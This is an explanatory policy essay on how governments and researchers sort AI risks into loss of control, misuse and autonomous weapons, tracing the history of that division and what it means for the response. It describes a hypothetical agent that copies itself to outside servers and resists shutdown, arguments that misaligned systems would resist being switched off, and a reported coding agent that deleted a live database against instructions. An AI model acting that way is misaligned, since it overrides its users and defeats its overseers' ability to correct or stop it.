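# Loss of control, human misuse and autonomous weapons: how policymakers sort AI risks, and what follows for the response

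## What are the three categories, and who uses them?

Policymakers often sort the security risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into three categories: loss of control, human misuse and autonomous weapons. In early May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI. People familiar with the plans told the newspaper that the talks could cover AI models that behave unexpectedly (loss of control), attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools (misuse), and autonomous military systems (autonomous weapons).

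The agenda was only a proposal, and the report of it relied on unnamed sources. Reuters relayed the story on 6 May in *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side. Beijing had not yet named a counterpart, although Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had joined discussions about setting up a channel, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing the following week and agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, but their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis*.

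The agenda items don't match the three categories exactly. The Decoder, in *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, describes the military item as autonomous weapons systems. Digital Watch calls it "autonomous military applications", a wider phrase that could include planning or intelligence software as well as weapons. "Unexpected behaviour" could mean anything from a chatbot inventing a legal citation to an AI system breaking out of a test. The misuse item, by contrast, is narrower than its category, since hackers with ties to governments also use AI and not every attacker relies on open-source tools.

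### What each category covers

**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and that regaining control is difficult or impossible. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep its online shop running as cheaply as possible. Although nobody at the company wants it to, the system copies itself onto servers the company does not own. When the engineers try to switch it off, the copies keep running and buying computing time, and the engineers have no easy way to stop them.

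Concern about such cases centres on frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a study written mainly at Chinese research institutes, sets no threshold of size or computing power for the term, because the frontier moves as the technology advances. Concern is greater when the model works as an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools and little human direction. An agent might create files, operate a website or hand parts of a job to other agents. It may do so before anyone checks, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice.

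There is no settled threshold for how bad a situation must get to count as "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A broader definition would also include cases where regaining control is possible but costly. The term "loss of control" appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill before the US Senate and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, finds that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of what it means.

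An incident in July 2025 was a malfunction that fell short of loss of control by either definition. An agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database although the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform then separated its development databases from its production databases, as the World Internet Conference recounts. The agent had disobeyed, but the platform could still decide what its agents could access.

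**Misuse** is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. For example, an extortion gang might download a model, remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests and have it write software that locks a hospital's patient records until the hospital pays. The harm occurs because the model does what the gang wants. Simpler forms of misuse are already common. Since April 2025, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which attackers imitate senior officials' voices with AI to gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money.

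Such a gang is a non-state actor, a person or group that does not act for a government. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan counts individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations among them, and argues that AI may give them capabilities that only armed forces and other large state bodies used to have. Specialists call this increase in a person's ability to do harm "uplift". Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the same Brookings collection, cautions against separating states from non-state actors too firmly, because models, data, skilled people and cloud services move between them.

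The agenda's "open-source tools" most probably means open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition of open source, which also includes the code, training data and documentation, under terms that let people study, change and share them. Downloadable weights are enough to create a misuse risk, because the developer can no longer recall the model or restrict its use, and users can remove its safeguards and run it where no one monitors them.

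MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that nearly all of China's models are open, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encouraged open models. They want the two governments to discuss how to make such models safer, but warn that Beijing would see any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

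**An autonomous weapon**, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, an army might launch a drone over the front line with instructions to destroy armoured vehicles. Forty minutes later, the drone's software classifies a shape as a tank, and the drone strikes it without anyone having chosen that target.

The words "once activated", which also open the common description from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, are important to the definition. They exclude a drone that a pilot steers onto its target, however much AI it carries, and software that recommends targets but leaves the decision to an officer. Some weapons now in use are borderline cases. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) cites a Reuters report that both Ukrainian and Russian forces have deployed drones that lock onto targets with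 cameras and computer vision. Whether such a drone counts depends on whether the pilot or the software picked the target before the lock.

### Three questions to ask of any harm

The three categories sort risks by source, meaning what sets the harm in motion, such as the AI system's own behaviour or a person's intention. Risks with different sources can cause the same kind of damage. A hospital's patients are equally badly off whether it loses its records to an extortion gang or to an AI agent that nobody can stop. Policymakers can usually identify the source by asking three questions.

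| Category | Did someone intend the harm? | Did the system do what it was told? | What kind of system was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No | No, or only in a sense nobody meant | Usually a capable model working as an agent |
| Misuse | Yes | Yes, by the wrongdoer | Any AI system |
| Autonomous weapon | Its users intend force, though perhaps not against this victim | Either | A weapon that selects and attacks targets itself |

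Whether an AI system obeyed depends on whose instructions count, because more than one party gives them. The gang's model obeys the gang but breaks its developer's rules. For sorting risks, the instructions that count are those of the person using the system. Even then the answer can be unclear. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, told ABC News in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that vague instructions might one day lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. Such a swarm would in a sense have followed its orders, but it would have done something the person who gave them never wanted. Most analysts would still class the case as loss of control if nobody could stop the agents, since no one had intended the harm.

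The questions about intention and obedience concern how the harm came about, whereas the question about the kind of system concerns what did the damage. An autonomous weapon can do harm for several reasons. The drone in the example might destroy a tank as its commander hoped, mistake a school bus for a tank, or be launched at a crowd by a terrorist group. Policymakers would probably file all three events under autonomous weapons, although the first results from a military decision, lawful or unlawful, the second from a technical error and the third from a crime.

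Some harms also fit none of the three categories. People may lose work or judgement because millions of others use AI in the same way, even if nobody intends harm, every system works as instructed and no weapon is involved. Bengio and colleagues put such effects in a separate group, systemic risks. The deleted database doesn't fit either, because it was a malfunction that people were able to contain.

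### Who uses the division

Officials use the categories most often, though seldom all three together. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, by Hass and Chan, reports that before the Beijing summit Treasury officials spoke publicly only of "security and threats from nonstate actors". Afterwards, Bessent described the aim as a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Both statements cover only misuse.

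Other official texts pair misuse with one of the other two categories. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the Trump administration stressed cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use in an executive order and a presidential memorandum issued in June 2026. A month later, in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi combined misuse with control, urging countries to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and to keep AI "always under human control". The two governments overlap most clearly on misuse, which may be why Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, calls it the most promising place to start.

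Summit organisers tend to use longer lists. The declaration governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, named misuse, control and cybersecurity. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), for the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI governance, has chapters on loss of control and on lethal autonomous weapons. It has separate chapters on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats rather than a single chapter on misuse. It also has chapters on manipulation, critical infrastructure and human rights.

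Security analysts approach these categories with an older habit of separating threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. A threat is ordinarily an actor, a vulnerability is a weakness the actor exploits, and a consequence is the damage. Misuse fits this scheme easily because AI makes the actor stronger. Loss of control is harder to fit because, as the Federation of American Scientists observes in *Converging Risks*, weak oversight of a powerful AI system could turn the system itself into the threat. An analyst who looks only for hostile people and governments would miss that danger, which is a fair argument for naming it separately.

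The separate names also let experts say which danger they take seriously. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that shortages of computing power and good data left no plausible path to a model that improves itself beyond human control. He considered it "more plausible" that a malevolent individual would get instructions for a biological weapon from an AI system and use them. Peter Slattery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the loss-of-control scenario more credence than Das did, but stressed how uncertain it is.

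Of the three categories, lists of AI risks most often leave out autonomous weapons. SIPRI notes that diplomats long discussed military AI mainly in terms of these weapons, and gave more attention to other military uses only from 2023. Studies of frontier models have mostly developed separately from that work. The World Internet Conference calls military applications an important part of AI safety but treats them as outside its focus. Xiao proposes a framework for the US-China talks that covers misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks, omitting the weapons item that the Wall Street Journal had reported. Chan includes autonomous weapons, but as a form of misuse, because malicious groups might acquire them. There are many competing lists, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) alone cites five, including one that consists of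 societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

There are many other ways to list AI risks, so the case for sorting them by source depends on whether knowing the source helps policymakers choose the right response. The World Internet Conference would set priorities by urgency and severity. It would contain frequent, fast-spreading harms quickly, and test systems before release where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. That scheme can rank a risk without identifying who or what caused it. People who sort by source assume that the cause matters too, because measures that stop a criminal may do nothing about an AI system that ignores its operators, and neither set of measures determines which weapons an army may use.

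## Where did the categories come from?

Computer scientists, arms-control diplomats and security researchers each developed one of the three categories, mostly without consulting one another. Governments began to combine them only in the 2020s.

### Separate beginnings

Loss of control is the oldest idea. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. He argued that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed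 to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Later writers combined Wiener's worry about wrong goals with Good's worry about superior machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both argued that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not reach its goal while off. Researchers call the underlying fault misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. This kind of failure can happen without a criminal or a weapon, and those who studied it looked mainly for technical remedies, such as better ways to specify goals and to correct a running system.

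Autonomous weapons became a political issue through arms control and international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, and campaigners doubted that a machine could do either. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, before any army was known to have fielded a fully autonomous weapon. A year later, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold expert talks, which began in Geneva in 2014 and have continued in various forms since. Because the CCW bans or restricts particular kinds of weapons, such as blinding lasers, its diplomats asked what an autonomous weapon was and whether armies should be allowed to use it, and had little reason to consider chatbots or computer viruses.

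*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was the first comprehensive treatment of misuse. Officials had already raised the danger at a congressional hearing and a White House workshop, but the report's 26 authors found no analysis that covered the whole subject. They drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

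Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI reduces the work an attack requires. A fraudster must research a victim to write a convincing message, so attackers had to choose between sending a few good messages and many poor ones. AI can do both the research and the writing, which lets them send many good ones. More people can then attack, more often and against more targets. Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to digital security, physical security (drone attacks, for instance) and political security, which covered surveillance and propaganda. They counted governments among the possible wrongdoers and thought the political dangers were greatest in authoritarian states.

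*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also set limits that later lists copied. It distinguished its subject from AI safety research, which dealt with unintended harm. It excluded mass unemployment as too indirect, and also left out dangers that arise without malicious intent, such as competing groups neglecting safety to stay ahead. As a result, it covered an attacker's use of autonomous weapons, under physical security, but not a war that escalated because both armies had ever-faster autonomous weapons. It still called the threat of such a war real and urgent.

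### Accidents, misuse and structure

A year later, analysts were routinely sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought this division useful but incomplete. They described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Accidents covered much more than loss of control, since most accidents end as soon as someone stops the machine.

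Each category led to its own remedies. People worried about misuse discussed reviewing AI research before publication and keeping powerful tools away from unethical users. People worried about accidents tried to make systems easier to understand and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both groups looked only at the last step before the harm, at the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong.

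They therefore added structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI. Their historical example was the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to bring about a war that few leaders wanted. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.)

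A fatal Uber crash in 2018 shows how the choice of category can change the diagnosis. Commentators first blamed the self-driving car's poor vision software, which would make the crash a technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Regulation or legal liability might have removed that pressure, but better vision software would not have.

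Autonomous weapons had no category of their own in this scheme either. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned drones that work like mobile roadside bombs as an example of misuse, but treated autonomy in military systems as a structural problem. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An army in that position may buy the weapons even if it knows they are prone to accidents.

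Negligence was also hard to classify. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong about existential risk ("x-risk"), one commenter placed negligent harm between accident and misuse, as harm that nobody wants but somebody should have prevented. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people can call an event an accident and still blame someone, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. Shah conceded that, outside product releases, the word "accident" does suggest that nobody is at fault. A government that classifies negligence as accident may therefore fund better engineering and overlook liability.

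### What Bletchley left in and out

Misuse and loss of control became official categories in November 2023, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named the two as the summit's focus. Misuse covered cases such as a "bad actor" using new AI capabilities in a biological attack, a cyberattack or interference with critical systems. Loss of control covered risks from advanced AI, which the government wanted aligned with human values and intentions.

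The summit was mainly about frontier AI, though the organisers allowed for a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. A UK government background paper, *Frontier AI*, had a narrower scope. It left out powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and acknowledged that it omitted many risks.

Britain placed misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation outside the summit's focus. Officials said that existing international bodies and national policies could address these issues better, without denying that they were serious. They cited work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. The introduction did not mention autonomous weapons.

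The delegates' discussions were broader than this plan. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that they covered misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI" and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. Delegates considered current systems relatively easy to control, but resolved to define which decisions people should never hand to an AI system.

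The delegates, however, discussed only part of the misuse category. On cybersecurity, they seemed to talk only about non-state actors, although many specialists in Washington were more concerned about China. Frank's explanation was that Britain had made a major effort to bring China to the summit, and an argument between rivals would have undone it. Treasury officials used the same narrow wording about non-state actors before the Beijing summit of 2026. In both cases, this wording let governments discuss misuse without accusing one another.

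Critics attacked the choice of risks. In a London speech on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether it was not "existential for him" when an elderly man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Civil society groups went further and argued that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety. CSIS reports that most of the groups that had come to London for the summit were not invited to it and met at the British Library instead.

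The government could fairly argue that a two-day meeting of about 100 people needed a narrow agenda. Its assurance that other bodies would deal with the remaining issues was less convincing. Britain was leaving bias and automation largely to the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. China, Kenya and Nigeria attended the summit but belonged to none of these.

### The International AI Safety Reports

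The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, which used a broader scheme. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was the work of 75 experts and appeared in May 2024. It grouped the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A further section of the same chapter covered technical and societal factors that cut across all three.

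The first full edition kept the three groups. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, listed thirteen risks:

| Category | Risks in the 2025 edition | Risks in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
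| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; the global research divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

Loss of control counts here as one kind of malfunction, alongside chatbots giving false medical advice, because in both cases the user meant no harm. Like the older accident category, this category has the drawback of grouping a fault that a company can correct quickly with one that may be impossible to correct.

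Systemic risks, the effects of widespread use, also overlap only partly with structural risks. Competitive pressure, which was central for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, appears in the 2025 edition mainly as a reason why companies and governments may neglect risk management. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the cause.

The 2026 edition covered eight risks, down from thirteen. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and intended it to complement broader work such as that of a new UN scientific panel. It kept all four kinds of malicious use but dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The organisers at Bletchley had also narrowed their agenda by leaving wider social harms to another body.

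Neither edition gives autonomous weapons a section. Bengio said in 2025 that this was because such weapons use narrow AI, which performs one specific task, and because other forums already cover them. The second reason is accurate, since the CCW talks were under way. The first holds for a drone whose software only recognises tanks, but would not hold for a weapon that used a general-purpose model to choose its targets.

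### From safety to security

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of them forms of misuse. The institute would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

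People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The technology news site eWeek called the new remit a significant departure, because the institute had promised at its launch to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Both accounts have some support, since Britain had already kept bias off the summit's agenda in 2023 but had not excluded it from the institute's work.

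Loss of control remained a concern after the word "safety" was dropped. Ten days after the speech, Kyle cited the 2025 scientific assessment in a written statement, which the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The statement presented the risk from models as a future danger and misuse as a present one.

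The renaming also brought closer ties to the armed forces. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted this partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI for defence and national security, and warned that such systems carry security risks of their own. Yet neither Kyle's statement nor the press release mentioned autonomous weapons.

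### Where lists put autonomous weapons

Lists that do include autonomous weapons put them in different categories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, sorts risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). It places autonomous weapons under the AI race because rivalry pushes armies to build them. The paper does not treat the weapons as necessarily catastrophic in themselves, but calls them an "on-ramp" to malicious use, accidents, loss of control and war.

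*The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Grey and Segerie (2025) of the French Center for AI Safety, counts the same weapons as misuse. It divides risks by who or what bears primary responsibility: people (misuse), AI systems (misalignment) or complex interactions that nobody intended (systemic risks). It includes states among the people who may misuse AI, so the category can cover an army's weapons as well as a terrorist's. It treats races between countries or companies as an "amplifier" that makes every risk worse, rather than as a separate category.

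The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* makes a similar choice after a much larger survey. Its database contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier lists, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Lethal autonomous weapons appear under "Malicious Actors", together with cyberattacks and other weapons. The repository separately classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. A weapon that strikes the wrong target can therefore be listed under weapons and still count as an unintended harm.

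Arms-control specialists begin with international security. *AI Risks Taxonomy*, Puscas's 2023 brief for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates weaknesses of the technology from dangers to global security. It places autonomous weapons under proliferation, the spread of weapons to more states and groups, because AI software is easy to copy and adapt. It also links them to escalation, since they can act faster than people can calm a crisis.

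| List | Main categories | Place of autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Center for AI Safety | Malicious use; AI race; organisational risks; rogue AIs | AI race |
| Puscas, UNIDIR | Safety; cybersecurity; human–machine interaction; miscalculation; escalation; proliferation | Proliferation, a risk to global security |
| UK government, Bletchley scope | Misuse; loss of control | Nowhere |
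| Bengio, 2025 edition | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Nowhere; explicitly out of scope |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse; misalignment; systemic risks | Misuse |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Seven domains, including malicious actors and AI system safety | Malicious actors |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* calls the way such overviews categorise risks "fairly subjective". But where each writer places a risk tends to match the remedy they have in mind, so the choice is not arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues want international coordination to slow the race. Puscas was preparing for confidence-building measures, steps that rival states take to avoid misreading one another. When autonomous weapons are classed as misuse, the natural remedy is to keep the technology away from people who would abuse it. That makes sense for a terrorist's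 drone but offers little guidance to an army that considers its own weapons lawful.

Even a list of risks written for arms control can put an incident involving a weapon under a category other than weapons. In the early 2000s, the US Army's Patriot missile system was involved in friendly fire incidents. Puscas discusses them under human–machine interaction because operators trusted the system too much and its displays were badly designed, while the system itself had not failed in a technical sense. Better training and clearer displays might have prevented those incidents, but limits on the spread of such weapons would not have.

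## Why does the source of a risk matter for the response?

The operators' misplaced trust caused the Patriot incidents, so better training could have prevented them. The case for sorting AI risks by source extends this reasoning by arguing that a harm's cause determines who could have prevented it, whether a threat of punishment would have influenced them, and which safeguard would have worked.

The source of a risk affects who can prevent the harm. Suppose a hospital loses its patient records. If an extortion gang broke in with the help of an AI model, the gang could have chosen not to, the model's developer could have refused to serve it, and the police could have arrested its members. If an AI agent wiped the records while doing an unrelated task, the police would have had no gang to arrest, but the developer that trained the agent and the company that deployed it with too little supervision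 could have prevented the loss. If an army's autonomous drone misidentified the hospital as a barracks and destroyed the server room, the commander who launched the drone and the engineers who tested it could have prevented the loss.

Threats of punishment can deter a gang that misuses AI, at least if its members expect to get caught. They don't work on an AI agent that causes harm on its own, because software can't be punished. A government can threaten the company behind the agent, but the company didn't intend the harm, so a threat can at most make it more careful. The prospect of a war crimes trial may deter a commander from bombing a hospital deliberately, but it does little to prevent an honest mistake.

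AI may make punishment a weaker deterrent, even for criminals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, observes that societies prevent deliberate harm in two ways. They make it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, and they make it unappealing, mainly through the threat of prison. AI could weaken both by giving many more people the expertise for a serious attack and helping them avoid detection, although it might also help the police to find them. An attacker who can automate the work also needs fewer accomplices, any of whom might have refused to take part or revealed the plan.

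The safeguards also differ. Checking who is using a model may stop the gang, but not the drone or an agent whose user is a respectable company. Requiring agents to get approval for risky actions may stop the agent, but not the drone or a gang running its own copy of an open-weight model.

### DeepMind's four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues grouped AI risks by "which actor, if any, has bad intent", not by the kind of damage, because stopping a hostile person takes different measures from stopping a hostile AI system. They were concerned with harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI) severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They defined AGI as systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

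| Area | Who is the adversary? | How the harm arises | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | The user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes | Keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile users |
| Misalignment | The AI system | The system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | Train it better, and contain it in case the training fails |
| Mistakes | Nobody | The system does not realise that its actions will cause harm | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
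| Structural risks | Nobody | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | New norms and institutions, worked out case by case |

"Knowingly" here covers any harmful behaviour whose cause lies inside the system or its training, even if the system could not state that cause. Misalignment in this sense includes much more than loss of control. For example, a loan program that marks down applicants from a minority is misaligned. An assistant that tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has only made a mistake, because the cause lies in the surroundings.

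The contrast between misuse and mistakes is the best evidence that the source of a risk matters. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so one remedy is to make the system more capable. With misuse, capability is the problem, so Shah and colleagues would ideally remove dangerous capabilities from a model altogether, though nobody has yet found a reliable way to do so without damaging its useful ones. A government that treated misuse as a series of mistakes and paid for more capable models could make the problem worse.

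The source of a risk also determines where an investigator should look. Misalignment is a property of the system, so examining the model should in principle be enough to find it. But an investigator judging the danger of misuse or mistakes has to study who uses the system and for what.

Shah and colleagues do not claim that their four areas cover every risk or never overlap, and for mixed cases they would combine the measures for each area. They develop detailed responses only for misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from them unlikely, except perhaps in military applications, which combine extreme stakes with competitive pressure. They set structural risks aside partly because an AI developer can do little about them. This is reasonable for a developer, but a government can change norms and institutions, so it has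 less reason to limit its response to misuse and misalignment.

### Entity, intent and timing

The MIT database of AI risks applies similar questions to much more material. Its "causal taxonomy", described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), classifies risks by entity (a person or an AI system), intent (whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (before or after release). The team could classify 1,480 of the database's 1,725 risks this way.

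| Factor | Share of classified risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI system 42%; human 38%; other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%; unintentional 35%; other 30% |
| Timing | Before release 13%; after release 62%; other 25% |

The most common combination, at 18%, is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system after its release, which is roughly what policymakers mean by misuse. Harm that an AI system causes after release makes up 14% when unintentional and 5% when intentional. An AI system's harm counts as intentional if it was an expected outcome of the goal the system was pursuing, as when it deceives its overseers. Loss of control could fall into either AI category, and the 14% also includes everyday errors, so the figures do not give a separate share for loss of control.

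Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human decisions through training requirements and the actions of AI systems through technical standards. The timing of a risk also helps identify who is responsible. Before release, usually only the developer can correct a fault, but afterwards the companies and people who use the system can also act.

These percentages count entries in published lists of risks, so the 42% attributed to AI systems is not their share of the harm. The database has no information on how likely or severe any risk is. One reviewer classified each entry, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way. The 20% under "other" includes risks that arise from people and AI systems acting together, so not every risk has a single source.

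### A hospital with three sources of risk

An invented example shows when knowledge of the source should change a decision. Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance each year of being put out of action. Criminals using AI account for 3 percentage points, an AI agent acting on its own for 1, and an autonomous weapon's error for 1. (Adding the points assumes that no two of these happen in the same year.)

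The government can afford one measure. It could screen the users of AI models, restrict what agents may do, or test weapons more strictly, each of which removes 80% of the risk from the source it targets and leaves the other two unchanged. Or it could fund general resilience, such as paper records, spare generators and agreements to share patients with nearby hospitals, which halves the risk from all three.

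Screening reduces the criminals' 3 points to 0.6, which leaves a total risk of 2.6%. Restrictions on agents reduce the agents' 1 point to 0.2, which leaves 4.2%. Stricter testing of weapons also leaves 4.2%. Resilience leaves 2.5%, so it is narrowly the best choice. If criminals instead account for 4 points and the other two sources for half a point each, the total is still 5%, but screening leaves only 1.8% and is clearly the best choice.

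| Measure | Risk left if the shares are 3, 1 and 1 | Risk left if the shares are 4, 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Screening users | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Restricting agents | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Testing weapons | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| General resilience | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Screening and resilience together | 1.3% | 0.9% |

The source of a risk matters most when one source dominates. With these numbers, screening beats resilience once criminals account for more than 62.5% of the risk. Resilience is the safer choice when the risk is spread out or when nobody knows how it divides, because it leaves a 2.5% risk whatever each source's share. A government that guessed wrongly and restricted agents would have left the hospital almost as exposed as before.

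Resilience wins narrowly under the generous assumption that it removes 50% of the risk from each of the three sources. If it removed 47%, screening would come out ahead in both versions. In practice, resilience would not help equally against all three. Paper records keep a hospital running after a ransom attack, but they are little use once a drone has wrecked the operating theatres.

### Is an autonomous weapon a source?

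Like the list of three categories, the example treats a weapon's error as a source of risk alongside a criminal or a runaway agent. Strictly speaking, this is a confusion, because "autonomous weapon" names a kind of product, while "misuse" and "loss of control" describe how a harm comes about. A road safety agency would make the same mistake if it sorted fatal crashes into drunk driving, brake failure and lorries. A crash caused by a drunk lorry driver would belong in two groups, and the agency could not tell from a lorry's involvement whether to pay for breath tests or brake inspections.

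Researchers who sort strictly by cause have no separate category for autonomous weapons. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists them among its domains, which describe kinds of harm, not in its causal taxonomy. Shah and colleagues discuss military errors under mistakes. Their definition of misuse requires the user to act against the developer's intent, so it would exclude a weapon that kills the people its maker meant it to kill. Someone who wanted a consistent list could drop autonomous weapons as a category and divide its contents among human decisions, mistakes and misuse.

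There is still a practical reason to keep autonomous weapons as a separate category. A chatbot's developer can help stop harmful users by screening them and having the chatbot refuse requests. These safeguards are much less useful when the developer built the product to do harm and the user is its customer. Decisions about acceptable use then shift from AI companies to armies, courts and treaty negotiators. Even so, the source of a risk does not determine the response by itself. After classing an incident under autonomous weapons, an official still has to find out whether it began with an order, an error or a theft.

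### The case for resilience whatever the source

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would rely mainly on the same defences against both misuse and misalignment. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, which means taking steps beforehand to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

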